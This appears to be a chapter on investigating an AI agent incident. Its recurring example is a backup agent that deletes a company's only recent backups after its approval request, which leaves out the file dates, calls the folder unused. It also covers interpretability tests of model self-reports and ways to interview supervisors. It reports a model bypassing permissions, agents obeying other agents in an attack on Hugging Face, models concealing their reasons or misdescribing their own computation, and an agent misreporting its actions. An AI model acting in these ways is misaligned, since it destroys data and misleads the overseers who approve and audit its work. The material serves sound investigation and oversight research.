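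If the interview is long, she may want a model to mark the answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test on 148 annotated agent traces in which the best model scored only 11% at diagnosing what went wrong. Current models may do much better, but she should still mark a sample by hand before she looks at the model's verdicts. The sample should include many claims that the model marked as supported, because a lenient judge errs mostly by accepting unsupported claims.

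## Checking the answers against interpretability evidence

The log and the reasoning trace can't show whether the note convinced the agent to delete the folder, because neither records what happened inside the model. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computation directly. They have compared models' statements about themselves with what the models were computing at the time, and have built tools that describe this computation in words. Most of their methods require access to a model's weights, which few investigators have.

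### Reading and altering activations

A language model passes text through a series of layers (Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62). For each piece of text, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer works on. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts. A researcher can find the pattern for "bread", called a concept vector, by asking the model to tell her about bread, recording its activations, and subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words.

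She can use the vector to read the model by measuring how closely its activations match the vector at a given moment. She can also alter the model by adding the vector to its activations as it works:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activations, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the change. A negative α weakens the concept.

Suppose she finds a pattern for "unused" is active just before the backup agent deletes the folder. The note says the folder is unused, so it would probably activate that pattern whether or not it influenced the decision. The agent might have deleted the folder only because the engineer approved. If she removes the pattern from restarted copies and the deletion rate falls from 65% to 10%, she has much better evidence that the pattern contributed.

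*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of research on causes inside models, uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, in which an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. Altering a model's activations helps test for this dependence by showing what happens when the pattern is missing, whereas reading them shows only that the pattern and the deletion occurred together.

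Altering activations can still give misleading results. A vector for "unused" may also carry other meanings, such as "safe to remove", and a strong enough change can disrupt everything the model does. Researchers therefore try several strengths and compare the effects with those of random vectors.

### How a model explained its arithmetic

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths:

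1. One path estimated the size of the answer. Roughly 36 plus roughly 60 gave a total somewhere near 92.
2. Another path dealt with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The computation they had traced did not follow these steps.

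The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training rewarded it for predicting correct sums and textbook explanations, but nothing required the explanations to match its own method. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites the model's account of its calculations as an example of an inaccurate self-report.

Like the model, people can misdescribe how they did a sum. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head might add 60 and take away 1, then describe carrying because that is how they learned to explain sums. This similarity is a good reason not to call the model dishonest, and it fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves with shared theories. But it doesn't make the model's explanation more accurate, and a person's account of mental arithmetic would be poor evidence too.

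Someone who did the sum on paper could point to the carried 1 afterward. A model that writes out its steps before answering can also reread them later, although they may not be everything that produced the answer. If the backup agent says that it ranked the folders by size and picked the largest, the investigator should look for that ranking in its trace. If the ranking isn't there, the agent may be describing the standard way to choose a folder rather than what it did.

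### Inserting a concept and asking whether the model notices

An investigator normally doesn't know what was in a model's activations, so she can't tell whether the model describes them correctly. Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, got around this by adding known concepts to the activations. He told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. He used vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, and in control trials he injected nothing.

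A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named it correctly, and did so coherently. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the word. Otherwise, it could have noticed that it was writing about bread for no reason and inferred that someone had injected "bread".

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and the production models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. The 20% is a best case because it comes from the injection strength and layer that worked best. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus usually detected nothing when the injection was too weak, and when it was too strong, the concept dominated its output and it stopped answering the question properly. Sometimes the concept affected what the model wrote without the model reporting it. After Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply was "I don't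 detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Even the successful replies contained claims that nobody could check. Opus described one injected concept as "overly intense", but the experiment tested only whether it noticed and named the concept. Likewise, an interviewer who gets a correct answer should not assume that the details around it are also true.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment on open-weight models, using 500 concepts. At one injection strength, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections and raised no false alarms. The base model, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and in 42.3% of control trials, which had none. Without the control trials, the base model would have appeared much better at detecting injections than the finished model.

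At these rates, a "no" from the finished model is very weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "no" lowers the probability of one only from 50% to 0.892 / (0.892 + 1), or about 47%. An agent's statement that it noticed nothing unusual about a folder may be equally uninformative, although noticing an injected vector is a very different task from remembering a file date.

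### Rival explanations for the detections

Injecting a vector might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking Opus unrelated questions to which it normally answered no, and Opus did not say yes more often. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect an injected thought would give it an opportunity to do so. But when Lindsey let Opus talk about any concept if it had detected nothing, Opus still detected 18% of injections.

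*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests a subtler version of the first explanation, that the concepts Gemma detected happened to point in a single direction that favours "yes". If so, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. The researchers took the differences between pairs of concepts that Gemma was good at detecting, and injected each difference in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection. Swapping only the part of a concept vector that lay along the main direction cut detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping only the rest cut it to 44.4%. So a single direction matters, but can't explain the whole result.

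The same paper traces detection to a chain of components, some of which respond to the injected vector and suppress others that would produce "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on separate components in later layers. A model can therefore detect an anomaly without being able to identify it. Lindsey's results with reversed vectors also suggest this. Opus often detected them but named words with no apparent pattern, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes this position in its title.

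This leaves a fairly modest interpretation of the experiments, which is that a model may have a general mechanism for detecting activations that don't fit the context, and may be able to name a strong concept once it has detected one. Neither ability would let it work out why it preferred deleting a folder to archiving it.

Training and wording also affect what a model reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised its detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Gemma also named the concept correctly in 24.1% of injected trials, up from 4.6%. The researchers suspect that training had taught Gemma to deny having thoughts or internal states. A flat denial can therefore be a trained habit, even when the model could have reported something.

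Gemma's detection rates fell when the researchers left out the usual assistant format, and Gemma started to make things up when they turned the exchange into a story or a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob. An interviewer should therefore use "you" for questions about internal states, though asking some copies of the backup agent what "the agent" did is still a good way to test for self-serving answers. Broad questions also worked badly. When Lindsey asked Opus only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes more often after an injection, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

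These models were reporting on a concept that was present as they answered. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a retrospective interview by injecting concepts into the earlier part of a conversation and asking about them later. The model, a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters, almost always denied that anything had happened. But a logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there, showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last few layers.

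Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its rate of detecting injected concepts from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in the model's guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If all nine were equally likely, perfect identification would have given about 3.17 bits, so the model was still missing most of the information.

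Telling an agent that it can introspect might help it report something real, but suggestions like this can also produce false reports. An interviewer should use a document that says this only with a separate group of copies of the agent, and include cases in which she knows there is nothing to find.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model had to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey wrote the answer for it, choosing an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude models usually said it was an accident.

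He then repeated the test but injected the concept of bread into the activations from when the model had read the sentence, before "bread" appeared as its answer. Opus 4.1 said more often that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting a random other word, or injecting "bread" after the answer, did not have the same effect. The model therefore seemed to be checking its answer against what it had been preparing to say, not just rereading the conversation to see whether the word made sense.

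This is some of the best evidence that a model can use its earlier internal states to answer a question about intent. The model seems to check its output against an earlier prediction, which would help it tell a planned action from an accidental one but would not reveal a motive. When Opus accepted the planted word, it also made up a reason for thinking of it. In one case, it noticed that its explanation was bizarre and withdrew it.

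The effect was strongest in a layer slightly past the middle of the model, whereas detecting an injected thought worked best in a later layer. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of introspection. An agent that can reliably say whether it meant to issue a command might still be unable to say what information led it to do so.

An investigator can run a similar test without access to activations. As in the experiment with swapped photographs, she replaces the deletion at step 41 in some restarted copies with a command that archives the folder, then asks whether the agent meant to do that. If the copies say they meant to run the planted command as readily as the real one, their statements are weak evidence of what the agent intended. However, copies that can still read the original reasoning trace may detect the swap simply because the trace says "delete".

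### Which internal states can reach a report

A model may be able to report some of its internal states but not others. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the states it can report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The title refers to a neuroscience theory that only a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. For example, people can describe a plan to go shopping but not the adjustments that keep them upright (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026).

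Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a neuroscience blog post summarizing the work, the lens measures how activations affect what a model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. It picks out the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places it in a band of middle layers.

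Claude can use a concept in the J-space for many purposes, such as using "France" to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But the model does most of its work outside the J-space, including producing grammatical sentences and recalling simple facts. When Gurnee and colleagues prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost more demanding abilities.

If they are right, more skilful questions won't reveal every cause of an agent's behaviour. The backup agent might be able to report that it was thinking of the folder as old, but not that it has a habit of choosing the largest item in a list. The parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition may be another process that a model can carry out but not describe, though this is only a guess.

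A concept in the J-space could easily affect what the model says, but its presence there doesn't guarantee an honest or complete report, because other factors might lead the model to say something else. The lens also averages over many contexts, so it may misrepresent what a concept was doing in one particular run.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Other tools aim to let an investigator ask about activations directly. Karvonen and colleagues tested three:

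- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator could select the part of the run where the agent read the file listing and ask what the agent thought about the folder.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at each position she selects, without needing a question.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into a small number of active features, each with a short label such as "file dates".

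All three kinds of tool had helped investigators in earlier experiments, mostly on models trained to hide something. To test the tools on ordinary behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE, their pipeline for finding causes by editing prompts. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Some copies of Opus could also use one of the tools up to five times. The researchers had already run the edits, so they knew the right answers.

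The table gives AUROC scores for 1,294 proposed edits to prompts for Gemma 3 27B, including results with two other models in place of Opus.

| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
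| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's much worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried allowing more tool calls, showing more positions per call, and leaving Claude Fable 5 overnight to try to improve the prompts and settings, but none of these changes helped.

The main problem seems to be that the tools describe what is present, not what causes what. In 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only three. They contained weaker clues more often, but these mostly repeated what was already in the transcript. Opus also tended to predict more often that edits would make no difference when it had these descriptions. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

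Some readings did help. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code, and the surrounding text seemed the likely cause. The autoencoder's descriptions focused on a stock explanation and didn't mention that text, which led Opus to predict correctly that Gemma would make the same mistake when shown the code alone. But in another case, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from another tool's default setting. Opus had been leaning towards the correct answer after reading the transcript, but the descriptions mentioned many famous streamers and led it away from that answer.

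Such tools worked in the earlier experiments because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a secret put into a model by narrow training often shows up as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. If a model is hiding a word, for example, an investigator can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In the backup case, the likely causes are the note, the approval and the full disk, all of which are in the transcript. Finding them in the activations would show only that the model had read them. The tools may be more useful for exposing a hidden goal than for explaining an ordinary decision.

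An investigator might still use the tools to get ideas, but may not need them for that either. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

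The test was limited to behaviours that a prompt edit can explain. The tools could only read activations, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool could have scored, and more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer traces. But the finding is more credible because three of the four authors work at Anthropic, which uses these tools in its safety reports.

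In their blog post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The claim describes a belief, but it is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that belief. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by altering the prompt or the activations.

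### What a "deception direction" can show

Hao and colleagues used activations to argue that models were concealing the reasons inserted into their reasoning. They recorded Qwen3-8B's activations as it explained why it had left out Einstein and other expected items, then compared those activations with vectors for three traits they labelled sycophantic, evil and dishonest. They had built each vector by contrasting activations with and without the trait.

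With extreme reasons, the strongest correlations for any item were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty, and they were almost the same with plausible reasons. The paper's abstract says that directions related to sycophancy and deception were "strongly activated", but these figures are maximums, not averages, and the one for dishonesty was the lowest of the three.

Hao and colleagues also do not report the most important comparison, which is how strongly the same directions were active when the model gave an honest explanation. "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" sounds like a mild complaint, so even an honest reply might be apologetic and match the sycophancy vector. A reply that openly admits to a hidden motive might match the dishonesty vector because it is about dishonesty. Interpretability methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random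 weights, so a pattern's convincing name is not enough evidence that the interpretation is correct.

Karvonen and colleagues warn in their post that researchers often take such readings after the event, when the model may be representing a deception that has already happened rather than planning one. If a copy of the backup agent has just learned that it deleted the company's only recent backups, a "deception" pattern might reflect its reading of its own request for approval, which left out the file dates. The pattern wouldn't show that the agent meant to mislead the engineer at step 38.

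A stronger test would compare honest and dishonest explanations on the same topics, then weaken the dishonesty direction and repeat the questions. If the inserted reason then appeared in the model's explanations, and weakening a random direction did not have this effect, the dishonesty direction would probably have contributed to the concealment. Hao and colleagues' evidence of concealment is stronger where the reasoning trace contains both the motive and a decision not to reveal it.

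### When the answer and the internal evidence disagree

Suppose the backup agent says, "I didn't notice the file dates," but a tool describes its activations at step 23 as "recent files, still in use". This suggests that the model worked out something about the dates when it read the listing. It doesn't show that this information affected what the agent did at step 41, or that the agent could have reported it, so it isn't enough evidence to call the agent a liar. The investigator can change the dates in the listing to fourteen months ago and rerun the agent from step 23. If the deletion rate stays the same, the real dates weren't making the agent less likely to delete the files.

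An experiment that altered activations deserves more weight. If the agent says the note convinced it, but removing the concept of "unused" doesn't change how often copies delete the folder, that counts against its explanation. But the researcher may have removed only part of the concept, or removed it from the wrong layer. Deleting the sentence from the note is a simpler test and doesn't require access to activations. If copies still delete the folder as often after both changes, the investigator can reject the agent's explanation with some confidence.

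She should be more cautious when a tool finds nothing. If the agent admits that it was worried about the folder and no reading mentions worry, the tool may have missed it or she may have looked at the wrong position. Agreement can mislead her too. The note may appear in both the agent's answer and the tool's readings simply because it is in the transcript. To find out whether the tool added anything, she can ask an outside model for its explanation before anyone shows it the readings.

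Many investigators will never face such a disagreement, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give customers access to the activations of their main commercial models. The investigator would have to ask the provider to examine them, and the provider may have a stake in the result. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, she or a specialist can examine the activations, and ready-made versions of all three tools exist for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B. But each tool works only with the model it was built for, so she may need new ones if the agent runs on another model.

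Internal evidence is most useful when an investigator can't test an explanation with a clean edit to the prompt. For example, she may want to know whether an agent suspected that it was in a test but never wrote this down. Many small details could have caused that suspicion, so it is hard to remove by changing one sentence. A reading of the model's internals might then be the only evidence available, but nobody could check it by rerunning an edited prompt, so she should report the suspicion only as a possibility.

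## Interviewing supervisors

At step 39, the engineer read a message describing the backup folder as unused and approved the deletion 40 seconds later. The investigator has to ask him how he interpreted the message, because the model's activations can't show that and the action log records only his approval.

She may need to question other people too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. One of them assigned tasks to agents that another team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model. If another team also set up the clean-up agent in the backup case, the engineer can explain his approval but not why the agent had permission to delete backups.

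### First-hand testimony and theories about the agent

A supervisor can supply four things that the agent's record lacks: what he meant by his instructions, what he noticed on the screen, why he approved the action, and how he or his colleagues set up or trained the agent.

The log contains the instruction to free 200 gigabytes, but only the engineer knows whether he was thinking of old logs and temporary files when he wrote it. Supervisors often leave out what seems obvious to them, and one developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had learned to tell agents to "do this in Python" even when no other language would have made sense. Supervisors also set agents up differently. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives.

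Supervisors tend to mix this kind of testimony with theories about what the agent was thinking. The interviewer should write the two down separately.

| Subject | What the engineer knows at first hand | His theory about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "I meant old logs, not backups." | "It took me too literally." |
| The request | "I saw the word 'unused' and didn't open the folder." | "It kept the file dates from me." |
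| The approval | "I was in a meeting when I approved it." | "It would have deleted the folder anyway." |
| The set-up | "I gave it write access to the whole disk." | "It only cares about finishing." |

A supervisor's theories about an agent's reasoning may be right, and an engineer who has worked with the agent for months may have good ones. But the engineer can't observe the model's computation, so each theory has to be tested with the same reruns as the agent's own explanations.

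The supervisor's reason for approving is harder to classify. "I approved because it said the folder was unused" is about his own mind, but people can be wrong about what caused their choices, as the shoppers in the stockings study were. His account of what he read and what he did next is more reliable.

The engineer's account of his instructions can be sincere but wrong, because people revise what they want while an agent works. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and handles files. The participants' idea of a correct result often changed during the task. If the engineer now says that he never meant to include backups, the investigator should look for something he wrote before the run, such as a message to a colleague.

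### The staff interviews in the Hugging Face investigation

Wijk and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers who were investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They don't say in their report whether any of the nine had supervised the agents during the test, so we can only treat the interviews as evidence from informed colleagues, not from supervisors in the engineer's position.

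The investigators asked the researchers for their impressions of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and to explain how OpenAI had put together the datasets. The researchers could give first-hand information about the datasets, which the investigators badly needed because they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. But the researchers were interpreting transcripts when they described the agents' reasoning, much as the investigators were.

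The agents had received requests and assignments from one another on their message board and may have taken them as instructions. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they complied.

A developer's staff can know that agents had such training, which the transcripts wouldn't necessarily reveal. The claim that this training caused the cooperation is a hypothesis. Wijk and colleagues did not pursue it because the agreed scope of their investigation excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Outsiders can't easily pursue it either, because OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from the published report to protect its intellectual property.

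There were other possible causes. For example, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which gave them a reason to look for help wherever they could. A good test would compare the model with a version that lacked the collaboration training, or present the same requests as coming from a source other than an agent. Without such a test, the remark is a useful hypothesis that researchers might never have formed from the transcripts alone.

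### How accurate are supervisors' accounts?

The engineer already knows that the folder held the only recent backups. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the event had ended and asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been. People who knew an ending rated it as more likely than people who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the description seemed relevant to them.

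This second effect may matter more to an interviewer. Once the engineer knows about the backups, it will seem obvious to him that he should have asked how old the note was, and he may say "I had a bad feeling about that note" even though he had not thought about it at all. The size of the bias varies with the task. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies, which is large enough to distort an account but not to make every account worthless.

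An interviewer can't restart the engineer from a point before he knew what happened, but she can borrow Fischhoff's design and show the original request, mixed in with several harmless ones, to ten colleagues who haven't heard about the incident. If eight approve it, the engineer's approval was probably an ordinary response to what the screen showed, although with only ten people the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The result wouldn't show why this engineer approved the request.

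Supervisors can also misjudge how much an agent affected their work. In a trial by the evaluation organisation METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on about half of them, chosen at random. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

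The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's follow-up in 2026 pointed towards a speed-up, though METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers had avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. But the gap between the developers' estimates and the measurements is still a reason to be cautious about testimony. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to infer the difference rather than remember it. The engineer would have to make a similar inference to answer "Would you have caught this if you had done the clean-up yourself?", but not to say whether he opened the folder.

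The delay before anyone noticed the loss creates another difficulty. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded aircraft in a naval game. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and another how many to use in attack. Each game lasted up to seven minutes and ended with a score.

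The timing of the defence had the greater effect on the score, and players did best when they sent out defenders late and gradually. But after a bad game, many players who had attacked early switched to attacking late and kept the same defensive strategy. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their play, and so the wrong adviser.

The experiment supports this only indirectly. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players did next, although they had asked the players about each adviser's mistakes and could have compared the answers. A player who held back an attack after a heavy loss may also have been acting out of caution. Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from the games people happened to play, without proving that it was best. Even so, the engineer has the same difficulty as the players. He learned of the loss the next morning, after the agent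 had taken dozens more steps, and he may blame whichever step he remembers best. The interviewer should ask him to go through the run in order before she asks where it went wrong.

### What supervisors look at

Dhanorkar and colleagues' developers rarely watched their agents work. They put more effort into planning the task beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards, and they had developed shortcuts for the review:

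- They treated the agent's plan as a fair description of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Agents depart from their plans, so a supervisor who read only the plan may sincerely describe steps that never took place. If the supervisor and the agent both say that the agent checked the file dates, they may both be relying on the plan rather than on what happened.

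These developers described their own habits, and nobody compared their descriptions with records of their work. They also gave their agents mostly small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so people who supervise long runs elsewhere may behave differently. But other evidence also suggests that supervisors prefer to check on their agents only occasionally. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Such supervisors may read no part of a run except the requests for approval.

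Supervisors make mistakes even when they look. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave their participants three tasks to run at once, and 16 of the 31 attempts that finished without technical trouble ended with a wrong result. In one of them, the agent reported in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. An investigator who interviewed this participant afterwards would have heard an account that matched the agent's, because the participant had only read the agent's text.

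The interviewer should ask "How did you know that?" after every factual claim the supervisor makes. If an engineer says that a folder was unused and that he knew this from the agent's request, he has confirmed only that the agent claimed it was unused.

When participants in these studies accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the last of the three studies, 12 people used a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A clear display can therefore give a supervisor a convincing reason to approve a wrong answer.

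*Looks Fine to Me* is the most useful of these studies for an interviewer because it compares what supervisors said with what they did. Thirty-six people used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants had been told that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

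Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where participants caught the defect and 3.49 on tasks where they missed it. Of the sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks, because people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low.

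"Did you check the request carefully?" is therefore a poor question, and a better one is "Compared with the other requests you approved that week, how carefully did you check this one?" The answer will still be weaker evidence than the experiment's ratings, because participants gave those straight after each task, while the engineer will give his after learning that the request he approved led to the loss of the backups.

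Records of a supervisor's activity are also easy to misread. Participants spent about 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, so forty seconds without a keystroke is not evidence that the engineer ignored the request. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they may have spent some of that time fixing it. Eye-tracking did not reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones.

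The participants' alertness may have depended on what they had just seen. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had involved an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect had come in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but an interviewer can easily ask a supervisor how the agent had performed earlier that day. An engineer who had just approved ten sensible deletions may have read the eleventh request differently from one who had just caught a mistake.

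### Do structured questions help supervisors find faults?

The US Army devised the after-action review (AAR) to debrief soldiers after training. A group goes over what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why, and what to learn from it. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested a version for people assessing an AI agent.

The 65 participants had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. They watched an agent lose a game based on StarCraft II. The game paused at two of the agent's decisions, and each time participants could see a diagram of part of the agent's search, showing some of the moves it had considered, what it predicted would follow, and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten known errors, such as a prediction that one building would produce two soldiers in a round when it could produce only one.

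Everyone first predicted the agent's move, then watched it and wrote down what the agent had done. The review group also had to say why they thought the agent had made that move and what they would change. They answered similar questions about each problem they found in the diagram.

| Average per participant | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall: share of the ten known errors found | 23% | 8% |
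| Precision: share of reports that matched a known error | 18% | 12% |

The review group reported twice as many problems as the comparison group and was no less accurate, so its members weren't just guessing more. But the questions may not explain the whole difference. The review group could also label the problems they found and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the comparison group could move around freely. Any of these differences could have made people search more thoroughly.

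Even with this help, participants missed more than three-quarters of the errors. They also had an advantage that the engineer lacks, because the diagram showed predictions and values that the agent had used to choose its moves. A language model's explanation of itself is not guaranteed to show what the model used to make its decision, and asking good questions about a misleading explanation could produce more detailed mistakes.

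An investigator could still use the questions when she goes through the log with the engineer. At each decision point, she asks what he would have expected the agent to do, what it did, why he thinks it did so, and what he would change. His answers to the last two questions are theories to test by rerunning the agent. She needs his account of the incident before they read the log, because afterwards he may not be able to tell what he remembers from what he has just read.

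### Conducting the interview

The investigator should start by saving the approval screen exactly as the engineer saw it, along with his messages and the agent's permissions. She should also speak to him before his team meets to discuss the incident.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an audience can affect what people say. Participants answered moral dilemmas aloud, then recorded their answers on an individual form. One group did this on a video call with six actors who posed as fellow participants and all gave the same scripted answers. In that group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. An engineer may likewise answer "Was the request clear?" differently in front of his manager, since that question, like a moral dilemma, is partly a matter of opinion. People may be less willing to misstate facts than opinions.

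Other participants heard a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. When it gave reasons, it influenced their answers about as much as the human majority did, but only 2.6% of their spoken answers differed from what they wrote. Venerina and colleagues think that these participants had changed their minds, although some may have just wanted to stay consistent with their spoken answers. Either way, the investigator shouldn't show the engineer the agent's explanation until she has his account. A well-argued explanation could change what he believes about his own decision, and he might repeat it sincerely in private.

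She begins by asking him to write down, alone, everything he remembers about the run, then asks these questions without showing him any records:

| | Question for the engineer | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What did you ask the agent to do, and what did you expect it to delete? | The instruction, and anything he wrote before the run |
| 2 | What else were you doing when the request for approval arrived? | His messages and calendar |
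| 3 | What did the request tell you about the folder? | The saved approval screen |
| 4 | Did you look at anything besides the request? | The server's record of his commands |
| 5 | What did you think would happen if you approved? | Anything he wrote at the time |
| 6 | Compared with your other approvals that week, how closely did you check this one? | The time he took over each approval |
| 7 | Who decided what the agent was allowed to delete? | The history of its settings |

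Next she shows him the approval screen and asks what he would add or correct. She waits until after he has answered to show him the parts of the log he hadn't seen at the time, including the file dates from step 23. She keeps all three versions of his account. If he first mentions the dates after seeing the log, that isn't evidence that he knew about them when he approved.

Some comparisons can refute an answer outright. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said that he reads and approves every line of his agent's code. If the engineer said the same about a 600-line change he had approved in 40 seconds, his answer would be true only if he had read 15 lines a second. Other comparisons are less decisive, because the approval screen shows what he could have read but not whether he read it.

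Everyone else involved should answer separately as well. The engineer and the colleague who set the agent's permissions may each say that the other was responsible for protecting the backups. The investigator might miss this disagreement if she interviewed them together, because they could agree on a more consistent story.

### Blame and legal exposure

A supervisor may have good reason not to be frank. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, she told its investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and that neither of her phones had been in use until she called for help after the crash.

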